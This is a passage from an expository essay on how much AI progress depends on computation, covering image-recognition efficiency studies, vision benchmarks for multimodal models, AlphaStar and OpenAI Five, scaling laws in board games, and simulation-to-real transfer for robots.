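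But the fit has no separate term for data, so the progress it attributes to computation includes gains from larger image collections. For the similar span from AlexNet to ViT-e, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 58 percent of progress to computation and data combined. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, since Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset from Thompson and colleagues.

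The three estimates of how fast methods improved are also fairly close. The last figure below is calculated from the regression.

| Study | What was compared | Time for methods to halve the computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained networks at AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 124 published networks | 9 months |
| Thompson and colleagues | 80 published networks | about 11 months |

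A regression like this can show that networks trained with more computation made fewer errors, but it can't rule out that the laboratories with the most computation also had the best researchers and data.

The relationship between computation and error is unreliable for extrapolation because a power law and an exponential fit the existing results about equally well but give very different predictions. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching a top-1 error of 1 percent would take 10^33 FLOP under the power law and 10^92 under the exponential. They don't expect anyone to use that much computation, and conclude that further progress needs much more efficient methods.

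### Does the value of a method depend on scale?

All three studies use a single rate of improvement for better methods, which assumes that a new design saves the same fraction of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

In a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the older recurrent networks they replaced, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves gives an estimated gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017. Most of the smaller innovations tested gave about the same benefit at every scale, but together they reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

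Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the changes they could account for had made methods 3,360 times more efficient by 2023 for a large training run. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the computation used to train AlexNet, the gain might be only 20-fold.

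If this is right, part of the credit belongs to both inputs jointly. A laboratory with small training runs would have gained little from the transformer, and one still using LSTMs would have needed far more computation. Shapley values split such a joint gain evenly. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would have happened if computation had stopped growing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how much this matters for forecasts by comparing the nine-month estimate for image recognition with an estimate, derived from Gundlach and colleagues' work, that includes only gains available at any scale. At the second rate, halving the computation needed would take almost eight years. The comparison isn't exact, because the second estimate is for language rather than images.

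Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones, so their bigger figures depend heavily on the exact slopes. They acknowledge that researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. If computation had stayed fixed, they might have looked for and found other methods.

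The evidence from image recognition is mixed. Erdil and Besiroglu report that a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when Karpathy gave it only as much computation as LeCun's 1989 network, so at least one modern design needs scale to be useful. But Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved at almost the same rate for ResNet-50's accuracy (every 17 months) as for AlexNet's (every 16 months). If newer methods helped much more at larger scale, progress should have been faster at ResNet-50's higher accuracy. Both accuracies are low by current standards, though, so the effect might appear only in larger networks.

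### Was computation abundant?

In 2018 the programmer Tristan Hume argued that researchers had more computation than they knew how to use. His main evidence was DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University had started in October 2017 to find the fastest and cheapest ways to train a network to a set accuracy. The baseline entry for ImageNet took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, a team from the teaching and research group fast.ai reached the same accuracy in 18 minutes for $35. A slower run took 30 minutes and cost $14.

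The winning team used techniques that were already known. It trained the network first on small versions of the photographs and later on larger ones, used less precise arithmetic where this did no harm, and increased the number of photographs the network processed at once. Hume reasoned that if slow training had been holding researchers back, they would already have built these techniques into their standard software. He also pointed out that researchers often chose settings by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient search methods existed.

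Part of the speed-up came from hardware. The baseline used eight older GPUs and the winning entry used 128 newer ones, so having more chips accounts for a factor of 16 in the 800-fold speed-up. The remaining factor of 50 combines faster chips with better software. Hume recognised this and pointed to results on the same machine, where training time on eight of the newer GPUs fell from 15 hours to 3 hours in four months.

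One critic replied that hardware could explain the whole improvement even in this comparison. The 15-hour entry had used 32-bit arithmetic, while the newer GPUs had special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which the critic expected to make training more than five times faster. Hume agreed that this made the result less impressive, but said that programmers still had to work to use the new circuits. He also gave a better example, Google's chip, which had used a 16-bit format from the start. Training on it still became 4.6 times faster, and the last doubling came after Google's engineers adopted techniques from fast.ai.

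Hernandez and Brown's figures also suggest that better software explains only part of the fall in cost. They report that DAWNBench costs fell 184-fold to $12.60, measured from a different starting entry. Over four years, better network designs had reduced the FLOP needed for the same accuracy only tenfold. They attribute the rest of the cost reduction to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

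Another critic objected to using ImageNet at all, because by 2018 it was a small, largely solved problem that needed about a ten-thousandth of the computation AlphaGo had used. The claim that computation limits progress is mainly about large unsolved problems. Researchers may have plenty of computation to test an idea on a small problem even if they would need far more to build a leading system with it.

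The critic has the stronger argument. DAWNBench fixed the accuracy in advance, so the contest showed that engineers could save time and money, but it did not test whether they could make a network more accurate. It can also be sensible to leave known techniques unused when computation is scarce. Spending weeks of an engineer's time to make a $1,112 training run cheaper may not be worthwhile, but it would be for a run that costs millions of dollars. Hume's evidence counts against the marginal version of the claim for ordinary research in 2018, when a few skilled engineers could apparently save more than a laboratory would gain by buying more chips. He described his conclusion as uncertain.

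### What machines still fail to see

Developers now test machine vision mainly in multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures. These models can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a college-level question about a diagram, but they still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some with pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text or symbols.

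The 73 percent depends on which questions Kelly and colleagues wrote and which models they used to choose them, so it isn't a general measure of how often vision fails. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which was a sensible way to find weaknesses.

Other tests find much larger gaps. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6 percent correctly at least once in three tries. No model scored above 27.5 percent on counting. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered easily, so these scores are lower than current models would get on everyday pictures.

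Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative than either score alone. GPT-6 Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Recognising colours | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Recognising objects, actions and their properties, including colour | 38.3% | 66.7% |

So the gap is closing, at least from the older of these two models to the newer. It is harder to say whether scale is the reason, because OpenAI doesn't normally publish how much computation or data goes into its models. The newer one may have had more of both, as well as better methods.

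*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether computation at run time helps. Its 17 tasks require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting shapes that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1 percent on the 85 test pictures. The best model working without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

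GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 percent with no extra reasoning, the same as when it wasn't shown the picture. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum increased the cost per question almost a hundredfold but produced only seven more correct answers. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. This is probably because longer reasoning can't correct an answer if the model never picked up the relevant detail. Models lost track of a line within the first step or two of following it, and they missed a larger share of the objects as pictures became more crowded.

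Letting the models write image-analysis programs helped more. Claude Fable 5 then got 50.6 percent right, though it took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63 per picture, while people needed about half a minute. The programs worked well for matching shapes but often failed on realistic textures, and the models often failed to detect the errors.

These results are about computation at run time, so they don't show what a larger training run would achieve. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) examines two families of multimodal models, InternVL and QwenVL, and describes a "cognitive ceiling", a level of error that persists on particular tasks even at high computation. This is evidence against the claim that more computation is sufficient for those models and tasks, but a different design or different training data might reduce that error.

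Zhang and colleagues think that models need new designs and training goals that let them return to the picture as they reason. Su and colleagues suggest collecting training examples for the weakest abilities, and point out that only a training experiment could show whether this would work. For counting and line-following, Zhang and colleagues' own program generates new pictures with correct answers, so a developer could use computation to produce as many examples as a model needed. These tasks are therefore a fairly easy test of the computation claim. If models still failed after heavy training of this kind, that would be stronger evidence against the claim than their current scores are.

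## What did StarCraft II and other games show?

Developers can generate unlimited practice examples for most computer games, but for few visual tasks. Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used such practice to build programs that beat champions at Go and the team game Dota 2, and nearly all human players at StarCraft II. The programs used enormous amounts of computation, but their designers also supplied human games, hand-written rules and new training methods, so the effect of computation is not easy to separate from the rest.

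### Why StarCraft II looked difficult

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, develop technology and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player controls one of three factions, called races, which have different units and need different strategies.

Programs had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but in those games the players take turns and see the whole board. A StarCraft player sees only what is near their own units and must guess the rest. Both sides also act at the same time, so a player who stops to think falls behind.

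A StarCraft player also has far more actions to choose from than a Go player, who has about 250 moves each turn. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the number of possible actions at each step as about 10^26, because one command combines a type of action, any subset of the player's units, a target and a time for the next action. A StarCraft game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

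Random experiments are nearly useless when a strategy requires a long plan. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. To test whether aircraft would be better, it has to construct the right buildings in the right order, over thousands of steps, and then fly the aircraft well. Its first clumsy attempts will lose to a competent ground army, so it learns to avoid aircraft.

StarCraft also has no single best strategy, because strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no earlier StarCraft program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although the best ones could see the whole map at once or take tens of thousands of actions a minute.

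### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program has a policy, a function that turns its observations into a probability for each possible action. At first the program acts almost at random. Training then makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, where the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win may depend on something the program did thousands of steps earlier, so many systems also train a second function to predict the final result from the current situation. Training can then reinforce an action that raises the predicted result without waiting for the game to end.

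In self-play, a program plays a copy of itself that improves as it does, so the games stay challenging. But DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a weakness called forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock will learn to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without getting better overall. One remedy is to make the program play its earlier versions as well, but DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft.

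### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, began by imitating people. DeepMind trained one network for each race to predict a human player's next action at every step, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

DeepMind then improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The main reward was for winning, but DeepMind also trained them to stay close to human play. It penalized a network when its choices drifted from those of the original imitator. In some games, it also rewarded the network for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

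The opponents came from what DeepMind called a league, in which twelve agents trained at the same time. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone and played more often against opponents they struggled with. Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. The exploiters were there to help the main agents improve, so they didn't need to be good all-round players. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players.

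DeepMind also limited AlphaStar to make its games against people fairer. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to each observation, and usually waited several hundred milliseconds before the next one. It still received a list of the visible units and their properties instead of seeing the screen.

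Three versions then played anonymously against people on the game's official server.

| Version | Training | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | Top 16% |
| Mid | Imitation and 27 days in the league | Top 0.5% |
| Final | Imitation and 44 days in the league | Top 0.15% |

The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that it beat all but the very best players. AlphaStar did not meet the 2016 expert survey's condition of beating the best players at least half the time using video of the screen.

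Epoch AI puts AlphaStar's training computation at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as the largest image-recognition networks used in 2022. A rough check is possible from the hardware. Each of the twelve agents used 32 boards of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and each board could do about 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second. At the 33 percent utilisation that OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, the total is:

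12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 18 percent utilisation, which is also plausible, so the estimate is probably right within a factor of about two.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and in that time OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions for each hero.

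OpenAI trained a program to play Dota using a known reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation, at a much larger scale. It had expected to need new methods for planning over many steps. In June 2018, OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores, mostly to run the game, and 256 GPUs. The program played about 180 years of Dota against itself every day.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals at the Dota 2 world championship in August 2018. OpenAI kept training it, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. By then it had used eight times as much training computation as when it lost, and had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

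Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that training their program took a total of 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Over the ten months of training, they changed the program more than twenty times, to enlarge the network or adapt to new versions of the game, and carried over what it had learned each time. They then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch using only the final design. Rerun needed 150 petaflop/s-days and won more than 98 percent of its games against the original.

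So someone who already knew the final design could have got a better result with a fifth of the computation. But OpenAI needed the first run to arrive at that design, which means the other four fifths went partly toward finding it.

### What people designed by hand

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had networks of similar size and used similar amounts of computation, but their designers helped them in different ways.

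| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 139 million | 159 million |
| Human games used in training | 971,000 | None |
| Reward | Winning, plus bonuses for following human strategies | Winning, plus points for gold, kills and other signs of progress |
| Opponents | A designed league | Itself in 80% of games, older versions in 20% |
| Fixed scripts | None for strategy | Buying items, learning abilities and controlling the team's courier |
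| What it received | Lists of units | About 16,000 numbers describing the game |
| Limits on the game | Four maps | 17 of 117 heroes and no items for controlling extra units |

Some of this help mainly saved computation. OpenAI gave the program numbers instead of pixels because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. Berner and colleagues also believed that the program could eventually have learned to buy items better than their scripts did.

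The choice of reward made a larger difference. In a simpler version of Dota with one player on each side, OpenAI tried rewarding only the final result. Training took about ten times as long and progress levelled off for a while, but the program still reached semi-professional standard. In that case, building human knowledge of what counts as progress into the reward cut the computation needed roughly tenfold.

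AlphaStar's league also helped. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured main agents at 1,540 Elo when trained without exploiters and 1,824 when trained with both kinds of exploiter, a lead that implies an expected score of about 84 percent. But each exploiter needs its own chips, so the gain came from both a better design and more computation.

OpenAI Five is good evidence that enough computation was sufficient for progress in a restricted form of Dota. AlphaStar is weaker evidence for the sufficiency of computation, because DeepMind had to invent the league training method and start from human games. Both results also support the claim less than their difficulty suggests, because these games are easy tests of it.

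### Was AlphaStar just faster?

Many players thought AlphaStar won by clicking faster than a person can. The complaint began with an earlier version, which in December 2018 won all five of its games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of AlphaStar's matches. In one game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute against MaNa's 270, and its peak was lower too. But MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when each action mattered. Korzekwa found six times when AlphaStar averaged over 500 actions a minute in combat for more than five seconds, and no clear case of a professional doing the same. He concluded that speed had probably decided the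 matches, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed.

*Did AlphaStar just click faster?* discusses critics' explanation for the loose speed limit. AlphaStar might have copied people's habit of clicking uselessly, and DeepMind would then have had to allow more clicks to leave room for useful ones. If so, the useless clicks would make AlphaStar look faster than it was. But Korzekwa's battle recordings suggest that AlphaStar's clicks were mostly useful when they mattered.

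The 2019 Grandmaster version had a stricter limit on actions, and its peak rates of effective actions were well below those of people. Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536 in small-scale training, and that removing it made the program worse. They suggest that a program with unlimited actions learns to perfect small battles instead of learning varied strategies. Those ratings came from games against other programs, so they don't show how a slower AlphaStar would have done against people.

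Wünsch said the later version did not feel superhuman and seemed fair. He had helped set its limits and is an author of the research paper, so he was not an independent judge. Komincz praised the new limits but said he could still see weaknesses. Speed probably explains much of the 2018 result and much less of the 2019 one.

### How much depended on human games?

The reliance on recorded human games is a more serious problem for the claim that computation limits progress. In the small-scale experiments, the full method reached 1,540 Elo and imitation alone reached 936. Training without any human data reached only 149, below the 418 scored by the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

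These experiments stopped at 10 billion steps, while each agent in the full league processed around 190 billion. A much longer run from scratch might have done better, but Vinyals and colleagues did not report one.

Other games show that recordings of human games aren't always necessary. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. OpenAI Five also used no human games, although its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements they considered valuable. So if a program can't find good strategies by chance, people may have to provide either examples or hints. More computation can replace some of that help, as OpenAI's experiment with win-or-lose rewards shows, but nobody has measured how much computation this would take in StarCraft.

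### One fixed game

A person who has mastered StarCraft can play on a new map straight away. A few weeks before AlphaStar's test, the game's publisher changed the set of seven maps in use. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and tested it only on the four maps that were in both sets.

OpenAI had similar difficulty adding heroes to its version of Dota. Training slowed very little as the number of heroes rose from 5 to 18. With 25, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players but was not good enough to play professionals in time for the April 2019 match. OpenAI thought the network might be too small or the new heroes might need more training, but did not have time to find out.

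Supporters can point out that the programs had some flexibility. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG, and OpenAI Five adapted with further training. It could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Still, both programs learned new situations mainly through heavy practice, which is possible only where large amounts of practice are easy to provide.

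### Weaknesses that strong play can hide

A program with a high rating usually wins, but an opponent may still be able to find one strategy that beats it every time. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that used a more humanlike camera by exploiting a glaring failure in how it managed its units. AlphaStar played the later Grandmaster test on anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the test therefore did not measure how it would cope with an opponent who played it repeatedly.

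OpenAI tested OpenAI Five by letting the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without them the figure is 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in all.

Go is the clearest example because researchers trained programs specifically to find weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

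More computation during play did not remove the weakness. The attack could still work when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a new version of the attack won 65 percent of games against the retrained program when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. After the program was trained further against attacks, another variant won 56 percent of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

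The retraining helped, since attacks on the retrained program won less often than the original attack had. But the researchers could adapt the attack faster than the defence removed the weakness. For the computation claim, this means a program can play far better than people on average and still make errors a person would easily avoid. Self-play produces an enormous number of games, but hardly any of them help fix this weakness if neither copy ever tries the attack.

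### How much strength does computation buy?

Games allow unusually direct measurements of how much computation helps. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) looked at DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different machines. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo had a rating of around 2,200 Elo, a strong amateur level. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, its rating was well over 3,000, a professional level. A difference of 800 Elo points means that the stronger player's expected score is 100 times the weaker player's.

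The gain came entirely from the hardware AlphaGo used to search through possible moves during play. All the versions used networks trained on the same data, including many human games. Brundage argued that observers had therefore given the new methods too much credit for the jump over earlier Go programs, which ran on much smaller machines. But he noted that AlphaGo's networks beat all those programs even without searching, so the methods clearly mattered.

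To compare this with other games, it helps to convert Elo into a measure of strength. If strength grows as a power of computation, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + (opponent's computation ÷ own computation)^exponent)

An exponent of 1 means that a player with twice its opponent's computation can expect to score two thirds of the points. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so an exponent of 1 corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same conversion.

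*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was the first controlled study of this kind. Jones chose Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could make the game harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, DeepMind's general method for learning board games through search and self-play. The largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet's training did.

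Every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo until play became perfect. Each added row and column on the board raised the computation required for perfect play about sevenfold. Results from small boards predicted those for larger ones well. If the pattern held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much computation as on a 9 × 9 board. Beating people could take less, because a program can do that long before it plays perfectly.

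In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used the same method on Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. The table includes their conversions of other researchers' results. The exponents for AlphaGo come from a simple calculation using Brundage's figures, and depend on whether one counts processors or GPUs.

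| Game | What grew | Exponent | Expected score with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training computation | about 1.3 | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Parameters, with ample training | 0.87–0.88 | 88% |
| Simulated football with humanoid players | Amount of practice | about 0.5 | 76% |
| Go, AlphaGo | Hardware used during play | about 0.8–1.2 | 86–94% |

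These exponents are much larger than those for speech and images, but they measure how quickly a program pulls ahead of its opponents rather than how quickly errors disappear. Neumann and Gros found that the network's error on positions with known answers was a poor predictor of how well it played.

The difference between Hex and the other two board games is large and unexplained. Neumann and Gros suggest that it might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his deeper as well as wider. Playing strength therefore doesn't increase with computation at the same rate in every game.

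OpenAI's result in Dota looks even steeper. The version that beat OG used eight times as much computation as the version that had lost the previous August, and won 99.9 percent of games against it. If computation explained the whole difference, the exponent would be about 3.3. It probably explains only part, because the network and the game also changed between the two versions, and Berner and colleagues warn that testing older versions under the newest rules makes them look worse.

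Training and run-time computation can also substitute for each other. In Hex, ten times more training computation let Jones cut the search during play about fifteenfold without losing strength. This is useful when a program has to act quickly, because its developer can do most of the computation in advance.

Such laws are harder to find when there is no opponent, because a score in an arbitrary game may jump or level off. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring performance as the least training computation needed to reach the same score. Performance then follows a power law in computation by definition, so that relationship is not evidence that computation limits progress. The empirical finding is that this measure also rises smoothly with network size and amount of practice, so a developer can work out the best balance between them.

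*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends this to other settings, including how many examples to process at once and how much to adjust the parameters at each step. The best values for these settings also follow power laws in training computation. A laboratory can therefore use small runs to choose the settings for large ones, which makes the large runs less risky.

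### Can computation replace experience?

In all these board games, a program that trains with more computation usually plays more games too. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the program ran its network forwards about 2,000 times for each backward pass used in learning, mostly to look ahead while choosing moves. Nearly all the computation therefore went into producing experience. Their results can't show what effect more computation would have if experience were scarce, as it is for a robot.

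One approach is to learn more from each piece of experience, which OpenAI Five did poorly. When Berner and colleagues trained it on each piece of play two or three times instead of once, it learned about half as fast, and training on each piece eight times might have stopped it from ever playing well. OpenAI's method works best on games the system has played recently, so it needed a constant supply of new ones.

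Other methods make much better use of old experience. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns to predict how its actions will affect a game and searches through those predictions to choose a move. DeepMind tested it on Atari games, simple video games from the 1970s and 1980s. The standard version used 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at normal speed. A second version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and repeatedly re-analysed old frames with the latest version of its network. It scored lower, but it replaced most of the play with computation.

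In 2021, EfficientZero learned each game from 100,000 steps, which is 400,000 frames or about two hours of play. Its average score relative to people was 2.7 times the previous record for that amount of experience.

MuZero learned its predictions only from a few numbers, such as the reward and the likely final score. EfficientZero's main change was to also convert each new screen into a list of several hundred numbers and train its prediction of the next situation to match that list. It therefore learned much more from every step, even in games where rewards are rare.

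Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about what this showed. Christiano expects progress to be fairly steady wherever many people are working on a valuable problem. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero was close to refuting this view, because it seemed to be a sudden leap in an area DeepMind had put substantial effort into. He wanted to know how much more play the previous best method would have needed to match EfficientZero, which is hard to infer from a ratio of scores.

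Gwern Branwen guessed that the re-analysing version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Christiano accepted that the figure might be higher, but he didn't think even a fourfold gain in a year was remarkable. Efficiency on this benchmark had already been improving by perhaps two to four times a year. MuZero had not held the previous record, and few people were working on the problem. He also thought it was an obvious step to combine MuZero's search with the better predictions of the previous record holder, a program from a smaller academic group, and that the main difficulty was programming it.

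Yudkowsky replied that powerful AI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. They therefore disagreed about how many people will be working on the important research, which a result on Atari could not settle.

A better method reduced the experience needed several-fold, without a larger supply of games. But Christiano expected such a method to use computation less efficiently, because it searches and retrains heavily on a small amount of play. If so, the new method let researchers use more computation in place of experience, and more computation would have helped much less without it.

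Later programs that learn to predict their surroundings, often called world models, support this interpretation. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, practises inside its own predictions. It learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without any human recordings. Larger versions of its network scored higher and needed less real play, the same advantage Neumann and Gros had found for larger networks in board games. So computation can replace some experience, but only once a program has enough experience to predict accurately.

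### General models as players

General-purpose language models offer another way to reduce practice, because they have already learned from what people have written. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the role-playing game Pokémon Blue without the millions of practice games that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five would have needed. Software written by an independent developer helped it by reading information from the game's memory and describing the surroundings in text. The model took hundreds of hours to finish, far longer than most people need.

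This is a small example of the transfer Cotra suggested watching for, from text to a task that requires long sequences of actions. But the internet contains complete guides to Pokémon Blue, so Gemini had probably read a lot about the game. A stricter test would use new games with no published instructions and compare how many actions a model and a first-time human player need to work out the rules.

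## How well does practice in simulation carry over to real robots?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five practised in the same games they later played. The equivalent for a robot is practice in the physical world, which is slow and can break the machine. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a real four-legged robot to walk in a modest number of trials, but they warned that long trial and error can damage legged robots. Researchers therefore often train a robot's policy in a simulator that calculates how the robot and nearby objects would move, then copy the policy onto the real machine.

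Simulation can make up for a shortage of data, but it requires more computation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated robot hand at OpenAI that ran on 6,144 processor cores and gained about two years of practice every hour. With twice the hardware, the policy reached a high score about 1.8 times as fast.

This works only as far as the simulator is accurate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that no simulator is perfect. Most treat robot parts as perfectly rigid and motors as responding instantly. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, so a policy may come to rely on a simulator's mistakes, such as an object that sticks to a finger when it should slip. The resulting loss of performance is the simulation gap:

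simulation gap = average score in simulation − average score on the real robot

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this from the reality gap, the difference between the simulated world and the real one. A policy that tolerates the simulator's inaccuracies can still perform well on the real robot.

### Domain randomisation

The most common way to build in that tolerance is domain randomisation:

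1. Measure the real robot and set the simulator to match it as closely as possible.
2. Choose a range around each uncertain value, such as friction.
3. At the start of each practice attempt, pick new values at random from these ranges.
4. Train one policy to get the highest average score across all these simulated worlds, without telling it which one it is in.
5. Run the policy on the real machine.

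If the ranges are wide enough, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation. These are some of the ranges OpenAI used for its robot hand in 2018.

| Property | Variation in simulation |
|---|---|
| Surface friction | 70 to 130% of the standard value |
| Mass of the object and of the robot's parts | 50 to 150% |
| Size of the object | 95 to 105% |
| Damping in the joints | 30 to 300% |
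| Commands to the motors | Random delays and errors |
| Appearance | Random lighting, camera positions, materials and textures |

A policy with memory can infer properties of its environment. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the network's memory held enough information to predict with 80 percent accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Randomisation takes a lot of computation, but in this case the extra computation made up for an inaccurate simulator. Learning to turn the block in one fixed simulator took about 3 years of simulated practice, which took 1.5 hours of training. Reaching the same score with every property randomised took about 100 years of practice, or 50 hours of training. On the real hand, randomisation raised the median number of successful turns in a row from 0 to 13.

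Randomisation had just as large an effect on vision. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated pictures to estimate which way a cube was facing. Without randomisation, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, about the same as random guessing. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated pictures and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

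Wider randomisation ranges can also make a policy too cautious. *Circus ANYmal* (2020), a paper on training a four-legged robot to handle objects with its limbs, found that the policy became more conservative as randomisation and outside disturbances increased, for example lifting its feet less so that it could react quickly.

### Legged walking

Legged walking is the clearest success. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to trot and gallop in at most 7 million simulation steps, and its policies worked on the real robot without further adjustment.

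ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, was harder to control. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained a small network on data from the real motors to predict how they would respond to commands, then put it inside the simulator. The simulator, including the network, ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The real robot then ran 25 percent faster than its previous record and learned to get up after a fall. The motor data, though limited, had made a very large amount of simulated practice more useful.

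Researchers next moved the simulation itself onto graphics chips. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that having thousands of simulated robots practise at once cut training to minutes, and that the resulting policies still worked on real robots.

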